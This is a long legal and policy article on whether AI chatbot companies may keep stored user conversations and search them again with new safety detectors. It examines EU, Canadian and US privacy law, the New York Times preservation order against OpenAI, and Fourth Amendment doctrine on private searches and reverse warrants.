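Under Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a company may store personal data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purpose requires. The law sets no fixed period, so the company has to choose one and be able to justify it. The law allows longer storage, with safeguards, for archiving in the public interest, research and statistics, but looking for dangerous customers doesn't obviously fit any of these.

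A company would have trouble justifying an archive of conversations kept for detectors that don't exist yet. It couldn't explain what the detectors would look for or when they would be ready, and the same argument would apply next year, so it might never have a reason to delete the data. Keeping flagged conversations for two years is easier to defend, because the company has a specific reason to think it may need them. It would still have to justify keeping them for two years rather than one.

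The company stores ordinary saved chats so that users can return to them, which can justify keeping them for years. Whether it may also search them for threats is a harder question that depends on the GDPR's purpose limitation rules.

The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that a company that copies customer data into a database for tests and repairs may not keep the copy for longer than that work requires. The case concerned Digi, a Hungarian telecommunications company, which had a legitimate reason to copy customer data into a test database after a server fault in 2018. Digi fixed the fault but forgot to delete the copy. About 18 months later, an ethical hacker got in through a weakness in its website and reached the data of about 322,000 people.

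Chatbot logs are an even more sensitive target because people discuss their health, marriages and finances with chatbots. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot company, had left a database open to anyone on the internet. It contained more than a million log entries, including users' chats. If a thief copies the archive, a company that keeps conversations for a year instead of a month exposes roughly twelve times as many. Encryption and customer-held keys reduce this risk, but a company can eliminate it only by deleting the conversations.

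### What the EU's highest court allows

The EU has tried storing records about everyone in case investigators need them later. A 2006 directive required phone and internet companies to keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for between six months and two years, as each government chose. Companies did not have to keep the content of calls or messages.

In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice struck the directive down. It accepted that the records could help to fight serious crime, but held that this alone did not justify keeping them. The directive covered practically everyone in Europe, including people with no connection to any crime, and did not adequately limit who could use their records.

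Two years later, in *Tele2 Sverige and Watson*, the Court applied similar reasoning to national laws. Governments could require targeted retention to fight serious crime, for example for people or places linked to it, but not general retention. *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) allowed general retention when a country faces a real and serious threat to its national security, either present or foreseeable. The retention order must have a time limit, and a court or independent body must be able to review it.

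The exception doesn't extend to ordinary serious crime. In 2022, the Court refused to treat even particularly serious crimes like murder as equivalent to threats to national security. Graham Dwyer had brought the case after an Irish jury convicted him of murder in a trial where prosecutors used phone records. Later that year, in *SpaceNet*, the Court rejected a German law that required companies to keep location data for four weeks and most other connection data for ten weeks, holding that the short retention periods did not make up for including everyone.

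The Court has been more flexible about less revealing data. In 2024, it allowed general retention of IP addresses, which identify internet connections, for investigating ordinary crime, as long as companies store them in a way that prevents precise conclusions about people's private lives.

These rulings concern data that governments require communications companies to keep, so they don't directly determine how long OpenAI or Anthropic may store chats for their own reasons. But they would be a serious obstacle to an EU law that required chatbot companies to keep everyone's conversations for future detectors. Such a law would cover what people wrote, which reveals far more than the phone records in *Digital Rights Ireland*. In that case, the Court found that the directive had not destroyed the essence of the right to privacy, partly because it didn't cover the content of communications.

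The Court does accept a more limited measure, sometimes called a quick freeze. Once authorities have reason to suspect a serious crime, they can order a company to preserve relevant data it already holds. For a chatbot company, the equivalent would be preserving a suspected user's log. This would help with a targeted search or a re-review, but other users' conversations would continue to expire.

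### The preservation order against OpenAI

A US court required OpenAI to keep almost everyone's conversations for several months because of a copyright lawsuit unrelated to safety. The New York Times had sued the company in 2023. The Times and other publishers argued that OpenAI was deleting possible evidence, including conversations in which people used ChatGPT to get around newspaper paywalls. In May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

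According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, as well as API customers without ZDR. It included chats users had deleted. OpenAI called the demand "sweeping and unnecessary" and challenged the order. The obligation to keep new data ended on September 26, 2025, but in October OpenAI said it would continue to store some user data dating from April to September because of the newspaper's demands. That data would exclude conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

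The Tumbler Ridge user's first account was active in June 2025, while the order was in force. If she had deleted her conversations then, the order would have required OpenAI to keep a copy. But the company could not have freely run a new detector on that copy, because it stored the court-ordered data separately, gave access only to a small legal and security team, and said it could use the data only to meet legal obligations.

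In November 2025, Wang issued another order in the same litigation, requiring OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. A district judge upheld her decision in January 2026. The sample came from ordinary stored chats between December 2022 and November 2024, before the preservation order, and the users who wrote them had not expected a newspaper's lawyers to examine them in a copyright case.

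An archive that a company kept for future detectors could attract similar demands from the police, a user's former spouse or people suing the company. The company could promise to use the archive only for safety, but a court might still order it to hand over relevant conversations.

The 2025 preservation order did not affect customers with ZDR, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve. It is less clear what would happen to the records that customers now store under Private Safety Processing or Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. US courts can order a company to produce documents under its control even if somebody else stores them. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* notes that neither company has addressed whether a lawsuit against it could reach logs on a customer's servers.

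## Purpose and consent: searching old conversations for a new reason

A company that still has a conversation is not necessarily free to search it for a new reason. Whether it may run its September detector on the messages the man wrote in March depends partly on what it told him at the time and partly on how much the search would intrude on everyone else.

### The argument from accepted terms

No company appears to have published a legal defense of rescanning, but the likely argument is short:

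1. Users accepted terms that allow safety monitoring.
2. A rescan is safety monitoring.
3. So users have accepted rescans.

The wording of current policies supports the second premise. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) lists preventing illegal activity and misuse among the company's purposes, "including by monitoring any Content submitted or exchanged on our platforms". That phrase doesn't limit the monitoring to new messages, or to detectors that existed when the user wrote them. The Italian edition of the company's moderation page, *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti* (2026), describes "proactive detection" and sets no time limit either.

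An earlier policy for South Korea from OpenAI (2026) listed preventing misuse as a purpose but did not mention content monitoring. A later version added the same monitoring clause as in Europe.

Anthropic's privacy policy also changed in 2026. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, compared the versions that took effect in January and July. The July version adds a purpose, "to protect your safety or that of any other person". The January version already let Anthropic investigate criminal activity and breaches of its rules, so a search for weapons requests fits both versions, but a search for users who might harm themselves fits the July version much better.

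Anthropic published the July policy a month before it took effect. But the summary of the main changes in its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* covers connected apps, identity checks and research studies, and doesn't mention the new safety purpose. If the man from March used Claude, he wrote his messages under the January policy and could have read the later summary without learning about that purpose.

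The first premise is weak because few people read the terms they accept. It is also irrelevant in Europe, where OpenAI's legal basis for preventing misuse is either a legal obligation or its "legitimate interests", neither of which requires the user's agreement. The terms still matter, but mainly as information about what the company does.

People can accept a general practice without accepting everything that might later fall under it. Suppose a patient lets a hospital keep a blood sample for testing. Few patients would object if the hospital retested it with a more accurate kit for the infection the doctor originally suspected, but many would object if it ran a new genetic test for dementia. Rescanning old conversations with a better detector for a harm the company has always looked for is like using the more accurate kit, while scanning them for a different kind of harm is like running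 the dementia test.

Defenders of rescanning could reply that the same argument would require fresh consent every time a company updates its live detectors, which happens constantly and which nobody thinks needs consent. But if a company announces a new live detector, users can decide what to type from then on. They can't take back what they typed last year, and they can delete it only if they learn about the search in time.

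Asking everyone for new consent would solve the legal problem, but anyone planning an attack would refuse, so the search would miss the people it is meant to find. A company that wants to rescan therefore has to justify doing it without consent.

### Purpose limitation under the GDPR

The GDPR allows a company to collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes", and prohibits later uses incompatible with those purposes. A company must first work out whether the rescan has a new purpose. If it told users that it searches chats for weapons requests, a better detector for those requests serves the same purpose.

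But the original purpose has to be specific. In 2013, the EU's data protection authorities gave "IT-security purposes" as an example of a description that is usually too vague. "Illegal activity, or misuses of our Services" is not much more precise. If a regulator found that wording too vague, or if the detector looked for something the wording didn't cover, the company would need to show that the new purpose was compatible with the original one.

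Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists five factors for deciding whether a new use of personal data is compatible with the purpose for which it was collected. Suppose a company builds two detectors, one for requests for help with biological weapons and one for signs that a user intends suicide, and wants to run both on a year of stored chats from European users.

| Factor | Bioweapon requests | Suicidal intent |
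| --- | --- | --- |
| Link between the purposes | Close, if the company already banned and checked for weapons work | Looser, because the aim is to protect the user rather than to stop misuse |
| Context in which users gave the data | Users can expect a company to look for such requests | Some users confide in a chatbot because they don't want a person to know |
| Nature of the data | Possible evidence of a crime | Information about mental health |
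| Consequences for users | A ban or an investigation, including for some biology students and researchers | Unwanted contact, or a police visit to somebody who has since recovered |
| Safeguards | Expert review before any action | Expert review, and a response limited to offering help |

The law doesn't assign weights to these factors. The bioweapon search would probably pass, because it is a more thorough version of what users already had reason to expect. The suicide search is doubtful, since a company that monitored chats to stop abuse would now be using them to assess its customers' mental health.

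The Digi case, in which a Hungarian company copied customer data into a test database, is of limited help. The EU Court of Justice accepted that testing and fixing errors could be compatible with the original purpose of collecting the data, because customers could expect it as part of the service they had paid for. A bioweapon search mainly protects other people, so it is less closely linked to the user's contract.

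A flag can also have a consequence unrelated to public safety, which is to override a user's choice to keep their chats out of model training. Anthropic lets users opt out, but as ThePrint noted, it makes an exception for conversations flagged for safety review. If a rescan flagged a harmless chat from last year, Anthropic could train on it despite the opt-out.

### The legitimate interests test

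A company also needs a legal basis. Its contract with a user allows it to process prompts to answer them, but hardly covers searching old prompts for threats. The more likely basis is legitimate interests. To rely on this basis, the company must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interests or rights of the people affected must not outweigh it.

Protecting a service from misuse can be a legitimate interest, but finding criminals for the police is harder to justify as one. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a social network can't, in principle, claim a legitimate interest in collecting data to share with law enforcement, because this is unrelated to its business. However, the GDPR's introduction accepts a legitimate interest in reporting possible crimes to the authorities in individual cases. Together, the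 ruling and the introduction suggest that a company may report a threat it comes across while protecting its service, but will struggle to defend a search whose only aim is to find people to report.

For the suicide detector, the company might instead rely on the "vital interests" basis, which allows processing personal data to protect somebody's life. OpenAI cites this basis for cases such as safety alerts about teenagers. But in the same ruling, the Court held that a social network can't use it to justify processing data in a purely abstract and preventive way. Vital interests could therefore justify acting on one alarming conversation, but probably not searching millions of conversations to find it.

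The two cases also differ in how necessary rescanning is. Somebody who got help with a pathogen in March may still be working on it in September, and if they have stopped using the chatbot, live scanning will never find them. A person who was suicidal in March and is still in danger may well write about it again, and a live detector can then trigger an immediate offer of help. People who have stopped writing are harder to reach. Some will have recovered, and a message about that time could harm them.

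The balancing test considers what users could reasonably expect. A German ruling on another new use of old data favors companies. In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a consumer group's request to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public posts, including old ones. The court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest, partly because the posts were already public and users could object. The privacy organization noyb had argued that Meta needed opt-in consent. Chatbot conversations are private, so a company planning a rescan can't argue that the data was already public, though preventing mass deaths is a much stronger interest than improving a product.

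### Health and criminal-offence data

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data about health, religion, politics and sex life unless an exception applies. The prohibition would cover the suicide detector because its output is a judgment about a person's mental health. The exception for vital interests applies only if the person is unable to consent, which a company can't know from a year-old chat. The company would therefore need explicit consent or a law that permits the processing for reasons of substantial public interest.

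Bioweapon searches can also fall under the prohibition. In the Meta case, the Court held that if a company collects a set of data containing even one sensitive item that it can't separate out, the prohibition covers the whole set. Every large chat archive contains sensitive items. Read literally, the ruling would also make live scanning unlawful without an exception, so regulators may look for a narrower reading, such as one that depends on whether the detector is designed to infer anything sensitive.

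Article 10 of the GDPR lets private companies process data about criminal convictions and offences only if EU or national law authorizes it. It is disputed whether a company's own suspicion counts as such data. The United Kingdom, which has its own version of the GDPR, expressly includes alleged offences. British law also permits some processing, under conditions, to prevent unlawful acts or protect people at risk, so a company might find a legal basis there for either search. In the EU, the answer could differ between countries.

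### Notice, objections and automated decisions

Article 13(3) requires a company to tell users before it rescans their conversations for a new purpose. Under its European policy, OpenAI posts an updated version of the policy and its date on its website unless the law requires another type of notice. Many users would never see the update, and people who had stopped using the service almost certainly wouldn't.

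A prominent notice would also let attackers delete their chats before the search. A company could avoid this by telling users now that it may recheck stored chats with later detectors, so that they have notice before they write anything it might search. This would not cover older chats, but the company would have a useful archive after a few months.

Users can also object to processing based on legitimate interests, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds that override the user's interests. The company probably has such grounds for the bioweapon search, since attackers could otherwise opt out. An adult who doesn't want software to search their old chats for suicidal thoughts has a much stronger case, because they are the person the search is meant to protect.

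Both searches would almost certainly require a data protection impact assessment, a written risk analysis that a company must complete before high-risk processing. An assessment of live scanning might not be enough, since it may not have covered old chats, former users or evidence that is hard to check. If the company can't reduce a high risk, it must consult the data protection authority before it starts.

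Article 22 limits decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects. In a report on its moderation in Europe in 2024, OpenAI described a system that tracks each account's violations and automatically sends warnings. A warning probably isn't serious enough to fall under Article 22, but losing an account that holds years of work may be. If the system also counted hits from a rescan, a user could acquire several violations overnight without typing anything new.

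Anthropic says it makes no seriously harmful decisions by automated means alone. However, human approval may not satisfy the law. In 2023, the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. A reviewer who approved nearly every flag after a few seconds would offer little protection.

### What Canada's regulators decided

On May 6, 2026, Canada's federal privacy commissioner and the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published their findings on ChatGPT (PIPEDA Findings 2026-002). PIPEDA is the federal privacy law for businesses, and the three provinces have their own laws. The full report, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), covers GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and deals mainly with the data OpenAI used to train them. Scanning for dangerous users was not one of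 its seven issues, but the regulators' reasoning is still a useful guide because training, like rescanning, uses stored chats for something other than answering the user.

Under federal, Alberta and British Columbia guidelines, a company generally needs express consent if the information is sensitive, or if the use is outside people's reasonable expectations or creates a meaningful risk of significant harm. The three regulators found that OpenAI should have obtained express consent to train on users' chats. OpenAI had shown new users a notice that chats "may be reviewed and used to train our models", but only once. People using the free web version without an account saw it after sending their first prompt.

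This weakens the argument that users consented by accepting the terms. The regulators did not believe that users had learned what would happen to their chats from a single notice and policies that many people never read. They also gave little weight to the small number of Canadians who had opted out, because people who don't know about a practice won't look for a way to refuse it.

PIPEDA has exceptions to consent that might help a company. The company may use information to respond to an emergency that threatens somebody's life, or to investigate a breach of the law if it has reasonable grounds to think the information would be useful. Both exceptions seem to assume that the company already knows of a particular danger, so they suit a targeted search better than a rescan, which starts without that knowledge.

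The regulators disagreed about whether public awareness can make up for missing consent. The federal office accepted that people now understand AI training better, and that OpenAI may therefore rely on implied consent for future models. A company could make a similar argument about rescans, since many Canadians learned after the Tumbler Ridge shooting that OpenAI monitors chats. But most of the coverage concerned a flag from live monitoring and the decision not to call the police, so people wouldn't have learned from it to expect searches of old conversations.

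The federal office also relied on OpenAI's promise to remove names and other identifiers from chats before training on them. A rescan can't offer the same protection, because its purpose is to find particular people. The nearest equivalent would be to separate the chats from their accounts for the search and restore the link only after a reviewer confirms a hit.

British Columbia's law has a timing rule that makes rescans especially difficult. A company can treat people as having consented if its purpose would have been obvious to a reasonable person "at the time the consent is deemed to be given", and this consent doesn't extend to a different purpose. If rescanning became an obvious possibility only in September, the company can't rely on this consent to rescan a chat from March. Alberta's wording is different, but in the joint investigation of OpenAI, both provinces' regulators refused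 to accept changing public expectations as a substitute for consent. Their main unresolved complaint concerned data that OpenAI had copied from websites. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), the two laws are more specific than PIPEDA and left the provincial regulators less room for interpretation.

Quebec's regulator was more lenient about notice, finding that OpenAI had adequately informed account holders about training. But it also found that OpenAI had switched training on by default, breaking a provincial rule that privacy settings must start at the most protective level. OpenAI argued that users had made a choice by accepting its terms. The regulator replied that this let them choose only whether to use the service, when the law meant them to choose their settings. The rule probably doesn't apply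 to rescans, because OpenAI offers no setting for safety monitoring. Quebec's law also allows some new uses without consent, including those closely connected with the original purpose, which might help with the bioweapon search, and those clearly for the person's benefit, which might help with the suicide search.

Under federal law, a reasonable person must consider the purpose appropriate, even when people have consented. The regulators accepted that developing ChatGPT was an appropriate purpose and that training on filtered chats was proportionate. They still found that OpenAI had collected too much from the web for that purpose. By this reasoning, wanting to stop a bioweapon would not by itself justify searching every stored conversation.

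OpenAI had also launched ChatGPT without a finished policy on how long to keep personal information. The federal office accepted the policies OpenAI later adopted, but Quebec's regulator did not, because the company had not told users specifically that it would keep data for model development and as a scientific record. A company that keeps chats for future detectors could face the same objection.

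The findings are not court rulings, and OpenAI disagreed with most of them. The day they appeared, the federal commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, called the duty to disclose risks to the authorities "a separate issue" and said it might lead to changes in the law, CKOM reported. Dufresne's *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada regarding a joint investigation* (2026) also called for Canada to modernize its privacy laws. Alberta's commissioner, Diane McLeod, made a similar point in *Investigation by Canadian privacy authorities into OpenAI results in joint report* (Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta, 2026). Until legislators act, a company planning a rescan in Canada has to guess how four regulators would apply laws written long before chatbots.

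### The US rule on changed promises

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR. Instead, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, uses a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices against companies that break their privacy promises.

The FTC's leading case on retroactive changes concerned Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading program. Gateway had promised not to sell or rent customers' personal information without their explicit consent. In 2003, it began renting the information to marketers, including the ages and genders of customers' children, and then rewrote its policy to allow this. The FTC treated applying the new policy to old data as an unfair practice in itself. Under a 2004 settlement, Gateway gave up the $4,608 it had earned and agreed not to apply material changes to data it already held unless customers opted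 in.

The FTC has followed the same principle since. It alleged that Facebook overrode users' earlier privacy choices in 2009, and that in 2020 the genetic testing company 1Health expanded the list of businesses with which it might share customers' data. In February 2024, the FTC warned AI companies that loosening their data practices through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to their terms may be unfair or deceptive. Its examples were sharing data with third parties and using it to train AI.

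If a company had already told users that it monitored all their content for a kind of harm, searching their old chats with a new detector for that harm is consistent with that statement. Gateway, by contrast, did what it had promised not to do. The company's case would look more like Gateway's if it added a purpose to its policy and then searched chats from before the change, for example by relying on a purpose added in July to run a suicide detector over chats from early 2026.

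Even then, to prove the practice unfair, the FTC would have to show more than a change of wording. It would have to show that the practice causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Users can't avoid a search they don't know about, and a wrongful report could injure them. But preventing an attack is a far greater benefit than $4,608 in rental income. The FTC does not appear to have brought a case over a new safety detector, so nobody knows how it would weigh the injury against the benefit.

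### Expectation without consent

Expecting a practice is different from consenting to it. Most shoppers expect cameras in a store, though nobody asked them to agree. Many chatbot users have technically agreed to content monitoring but would still be surprised to learn that an employee had read their chat.

If expectations were all that mattered, a company could create its own permission by announcing rescans often enough for people to get used to them. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, set out in a 2004 article and her book *Privacy in Context* (2010), offers a way to avoid this problem. She argues that privacy depends on whether information flows in ways that suit the setting in which people shared it. A patient's diagnosis can properly pass from a doctor to a specialist, but not to the patient's employer.

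Nissenbaum describes each flow of information by five features: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it passes between them. When the company rescans the man's chats in September, the first four are initially the same as in March. He sent questions about guards and police response times, and the company's software reads them. But the terms have changed. He sent the questions to get answers, subject to whatever checks the company ran at the time, and the company now treats them as a permanent record that it can judge again whenever its standards change. If the detector flags him, the recipient changes too, from software to a reviewer and perhaps to the police.

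Nissenbaum counts a departure from the usual norms against a practice, but thinks it may be justified if the new flow of information serves the values and goals of the setting better than the old one. Hospitals sometimes re-examine old scans after discovering that a test was unreliable, and patients generally welcome this because the hospital is trying to help them. The suicide search also aims to help the users whose conversations are searched, but the bioweapon search treats users as suspects to protect other people.

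The theory is harder to apply to chatbots than to hospitals because people use one chatbot as a search engine, a colleague, a diary and a therapist, and each use has different norms. Few people would expect privacy for a request to enhance a virus, but many who write about despair would expect something close to a therapist's discretion. Therapists may have to act on a serious threat, but they don't normally reread all their former clients' notes when the profession revises its warning signs.

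### People who never agreed

Many chats contain information about people other than the user. A woman might describe her brother's depression or paste in her former husband's threats. Neither man accepted any terms, and neither is likely to know the conversation exists. The Canadian regulators noted that chats can contain sensitive opinions about other identifiable people, which the filter OpenAI used at the time did not remove.

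Companies acknowledge the problem mainly in connection with training. In 2024, Anthropic published a notice saying that it may incidentally process information about people who don't use its services, and in 2025 it renamed the notice its Non-User Privacy Policy. Anthropic lists flagged chats as a source of data in its notice on training, so a flag on the woman's conversation could also put her brother's story into training data.

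In a rescan for violence, the detector might flag the woman who reported her former husband's threats because of those threats. A careful reviewer would see that he had made them, but would be reading an accusation against somebody who can't reply. The GDPR normally requires a company to inform people whose data it gets from others, unless this would take disproportionate effort. That exception almost certainly excuses the company from contacting everyone mentioned in millions of chats, but the case for applying it is weaker once the company has picked out one person and opened a file on him.

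Former users accepted the terms but no longer use the service. If they deleted their accounts, most of their chats should be gone within about 30 days, so a rescan would mainly reach people who had left in the past month and people the company had banned. An older version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* also allowed the company to link flagged material back to the responsible user after separating it from the account. A much larger group has stopped logging in without deleting their accounts. Their chats may remain for years, and they are the least likely to see a notice, object to a search or defend themselves against a flag.

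A company could leave both groups out. That would be sensible for the suicide search, since the company no longer provides them a service through which it could offer help. For the bioweapons search it would be a serious gap, because someone who got what they needed in March has good reason to stop using the service.

### Narrower and broader rescans

The GDPR's balancing test and Canada's test of appropriate purpose both weigh a search's intrusion against its likely benefits. The result depends on how the company designs the search, starting with the harm it looks for. A search limited to weapons that could kill thousands of people is easier to defend than one that also covers drug use, insults and fraud. But even a search for the most severe harms isn't justified if the detector is useless. If real bioweapon projects are much rarer than one chat in a million, a search would expose even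 more harmless people for each real project it found than in the invented archive.

The age of the conversations also matters. If the company in that example searched only the latest 90 days, it would find about 44 threats instead of 180, and wrongly flag about 120 harmless chats instead of 500. Many of the 136 threats it missed would be plans that people had already carried out or dropped. A 90-day limit would therefore work better for finding planned shootings than for finding weapons that take a year to develop.

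The company can also leave most of the reading to software, which doesn't need to see account names. An automated search can still affect privacy, though some people think privacy is not at stake until a human reads something. The search can make people more careful about what they write, and it determines whose chats a human will read. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, the Court of Justice found that merely keeping phone records could make people feel they were under constant surveillance.

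Privacy groups and police chiefs disagree about whether any such limits are enough. European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, agrees with the European Parliament that companies should search only suspects' messages, with a court's approval. Applied to chatbots, that would rule out every rescan, however carefully designed. When Apple planned in 2021 to check iPhone photos for known abuse images, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American group, warned that a system built for one kind of content could easily be extended to others. Yahoo had reportedly already extended its email filter in this way. Apple later abandoned its plan.

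In April 2024, Europe's police chiefs jointly called for technology companies to remain able to proactively identify illegal activity on their platforms, including terrorism, murder, drug smuggling and human trafficking as well as child abuse. They were arguing against the spread of end-to-end encryption and did not discuss rescans, but a company that stores readable chats has the ability they want to preserve. The EU's data protection authorities, however, objected to part of a 2022 proposal for compulsory scanning. They concluded that searching messages for signs of grooming went beyond what was necessary and proportionate, and recommended removing it from the proposal.

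Outside approval could prevent some of the expansion that privacy groups fear. Before each search, a company might have to tell an independent body what harm it is looking for, what period the search covers, how many conversations it expects to flag wrongly and at what point it would stop. It could also announce the search afterward, when notice would no longer help attackers delete evidence, although this would not satisfy a law that requires advance notice. The approving body would need to run its own tests of the detector. During the Canadian investigation, OpenAI refused the regulators' request to examine its systems, citing security, confidentiality and operational reasons, so the regulators had to rely largely on documents, interviews and the company's account.

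## When a government asks for the search

Constitutional limits on searches bind governments but generally not companies. If a company decides on its own to rescan its stored chats, a user can't object that it had no warrant. The police would need a warrant to run the same detector over the same archive, and a judge might have no power to grant one. The difficult cases are those in which a company searches because an official has asked it to.

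Companies initiate most known referrals. In October 2026, for example, deputies arrested a woman at home after Anthropic reported her for allegedly threatening in a Claude chat to "shoot up" a Florida sheriff's office, according to *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026). No official had asked Anthropic to look for her.

### When a company acts for the government

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches and generally requires officials to get a warrant. It also applies to private parties acting as government agents. Under *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), whether a private party is acting as an agent depends on "the degree of the Government's participation", as quoted in Lexipol's *Is Non-Governmental AI Searching a Private Search?*. Some of the federal rules in that case allowed but did not require railway companies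 to test employees for drugs. The Supreme Court still treated the tests as government action, because the government had removed the legal obstacles to them, made clear that it favored them, and wanted to share the results. An official can therefore make a company a government agent without ordering it to search.

Wisconsin's Supreme Court unanimously held that Google acted as a private party when it scanned the account of a man named Rauch Sharak for child abuse images, Courthouse News reported. US law helps Google's case because it requires companies to report the abuse images they find but not to look for them. If Congress made the search compulsory, defendants could argue that every company was searching on the government's behalf without a warrant.

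A company could lose this protection for a rescan even if its live scanning counted as a private search. Suppose the FBI asks a company to run a new detector over last year's chats and send it the hits. The company would say that it has its own reasons to want attackers off its service, but the FBI would have chosen the search and received the results.

### What the police may open

Under the private search doctrine, police can repeat a company's search without a warrant but can't go beyond it, even if the company sends them more than it searched. In the leading case, *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), FedEx employees opened a damaged package, found white powder and called a federal drug agent. The agent didn't need a warrant to look inside because he learned nothing that the employees hadn't already found.

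Courts disagree about how to apply this when a computer did the search. In the four cases below, a company's software matched a user's files with known abuse images, and the company reported the files to NCMEC, the US clearing house for such material.

| Case and federal appeals court | What the software matched | Had an employee looked at the user's files? | What officials opened without a warrant | What the court held |
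| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Ackerman* (Tenth Circuit, 2016) | One of four images attached to an AOL email | No | An NCMEC analyst opened the email and all four images | NCMEC counted as part of the government or its agent, and went beyond AOL's search |
| *Reddick* (Fifth Circuit, 2018) | Images uploaded to Microsoft's cloud storage | No | A detective opened the matching files | Lawful, because he only confirmed what the match had established |
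| *Wilson* (Ninth Circuit, 2021) | Four images attached to emails in a Google account | No | An officer opened all four | Unlawful, and the court vacated the conviction |
| *Maher* (Second Circuit, 2024) | One image in a Google email account | No | A state police investigator opened it | Unlawful, but the conviction stood because the police had acted in good faith |

*Ackerman* supports the narrowest conclusion. The analyst opened an email and three images that AOL's software had not matched, and any of them could have been innocent and private.

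The other three cases depend on what the company learns from a match. In *Reddick*, the judges considered hash matching accurate enough that opening the file revealed nothing important. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *United States v. Wilson* (2021), because the officer had learned what the pictures showed and used his descriptions to get a warrant for the rest of the account. A Google employee had once viewed matching images in somebody else's files, but that did not reduce Wilson's privacy in his own. A California appeals court had already upheld the search of the same four images.

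In *United States v. Maher* (2024), prosecutors also argued before the Second Circuit that Maher had given up his privacy by accepting Google's terms. In those terms, Google warned that it might review content, but added "please don't assume that we do". The judges rejected the argument. A company that mentions monitoring in its terms therefore doesn't necessarily give the police permission to read its users' chats.

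The disagreement has since widened to three federal appeals courts on each side. In March 2026, the Fourth Circuit sided with *Wilson* and *Maher* in *United States v. Lowers*. In July, in *United States v. Brillhart*, the Eleventh Circuit sided with *Reddick* and an earlier Sixth Circuit ruling, reasoning that a hash is calculated from the whole file and is more than a label on the outside. The split matters less in practice than the count suggests, because courts often admit the evidence anyway if the police reasonably believed they were acting lawfully.

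A rescan of conversations would be harder to defend than any of these searches. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Johnson* (2026), Google had used software that also recognizes altered or partial copies of known videos. The judges knew of no court that had accepted an inexact match as a private search, and they declined to do so. A detector that estimates a user's intent is much less exact than Google's video software. The *Jacobsen* doctrine requires "virtual certainty" about what the police will find, but in the invented archive, the new detector was right about one flagged chat in 250.

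A company can avoid much of this problem by having an employee read a flagged chat before reporting it. If an employee has read the three conversations from March, the police can probably read them too. They would still need a warrant for the rest of the man's account, including any chats about the crime novel he may be writing. But human review makes no difference if the company was acting for the government from the start.

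### Searching everyone to find a suspect

Police can also get a court to order a search. Unlike an ordinary warrant, which starts with a suspect, a reverse warrant starts with a clue and requires a company to identify the people who fit it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes two main types. Police use a geofence warrant to find out which phones were in a certain area at a certain time, and a keyword warrant to find out who searched the internet for a certain term.

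The Supreme Court's recent rulings on stored data began with *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which investigators obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone location records without a warrant. The Court held that this was a search, even though the phone companies owned the records. It was concerned that such records cover everyone, including people nobody suspects, and let the police look into the past. Chat archives also have these two features.

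The Supreme Court took up geofence warrants in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia, the police obtained a warrant for data on phones within 150 meters of the building. Google had to query the location histories of 500 to 600 million users to answer it, according to *Supreme Court urged to restore Fourth Amendment protections for digital data*, an account by the advocacy group Pacific Legal Foundation. Google first produced anonymous data and eventually gave the police three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

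On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled six to three that the police conducted a search when they obtained Chatrie's location data, even though the data covered only about two hours. The government had argued that he gave up his privacy by sharing his location with Google. The majority disagreed, comparing location histories to the emails, documents and photographs that people store with Google but still regard as their own. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* describes whether chatbot conversations have the same protection as an open question, but they resemble emails and diaries at least as closely as a list of locations does.

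The Court didn't decide whether the warrant was valid and sent that question back to the Fourth Circuit. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) points out that nobody yet knows whether a geofence warrant can be valid. The Fifth Circuit held in 2024 that it can't be, because the company must search every user's data before anyone knows whom to suspect. That reasoning would rule out a court-ordered rescan of a chat archive, however carefully the police described what they wanted.

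State courts have taken different approaches to keyword warrants. After an arson killed five people in Denver in 2020, police asked Google who had recently searched for the address of the house. In *People v. Seymour* (2023), Colorado's Supreme Court recognized a privacy interest in search histories and assumed the warrant was defective, but admitted the evidence because police had acted in good faith. In December 2025, the lead opinion in a Pennsylvania Supreme Court case found no reasonable expectation of privacy in ordinary Google searches. *Chatrie* has made that view harder to defend.

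### An order to search every chat

An order to search every stored chat for an exact phrase would closely resemble a keyword warrant. Its validity would probably depend on how unusual the phrase was and how short a period the search covered. Few innocent people would have typed the text of an unpublished ransom note, but many would have asked how long police take to reach an industrial estate.

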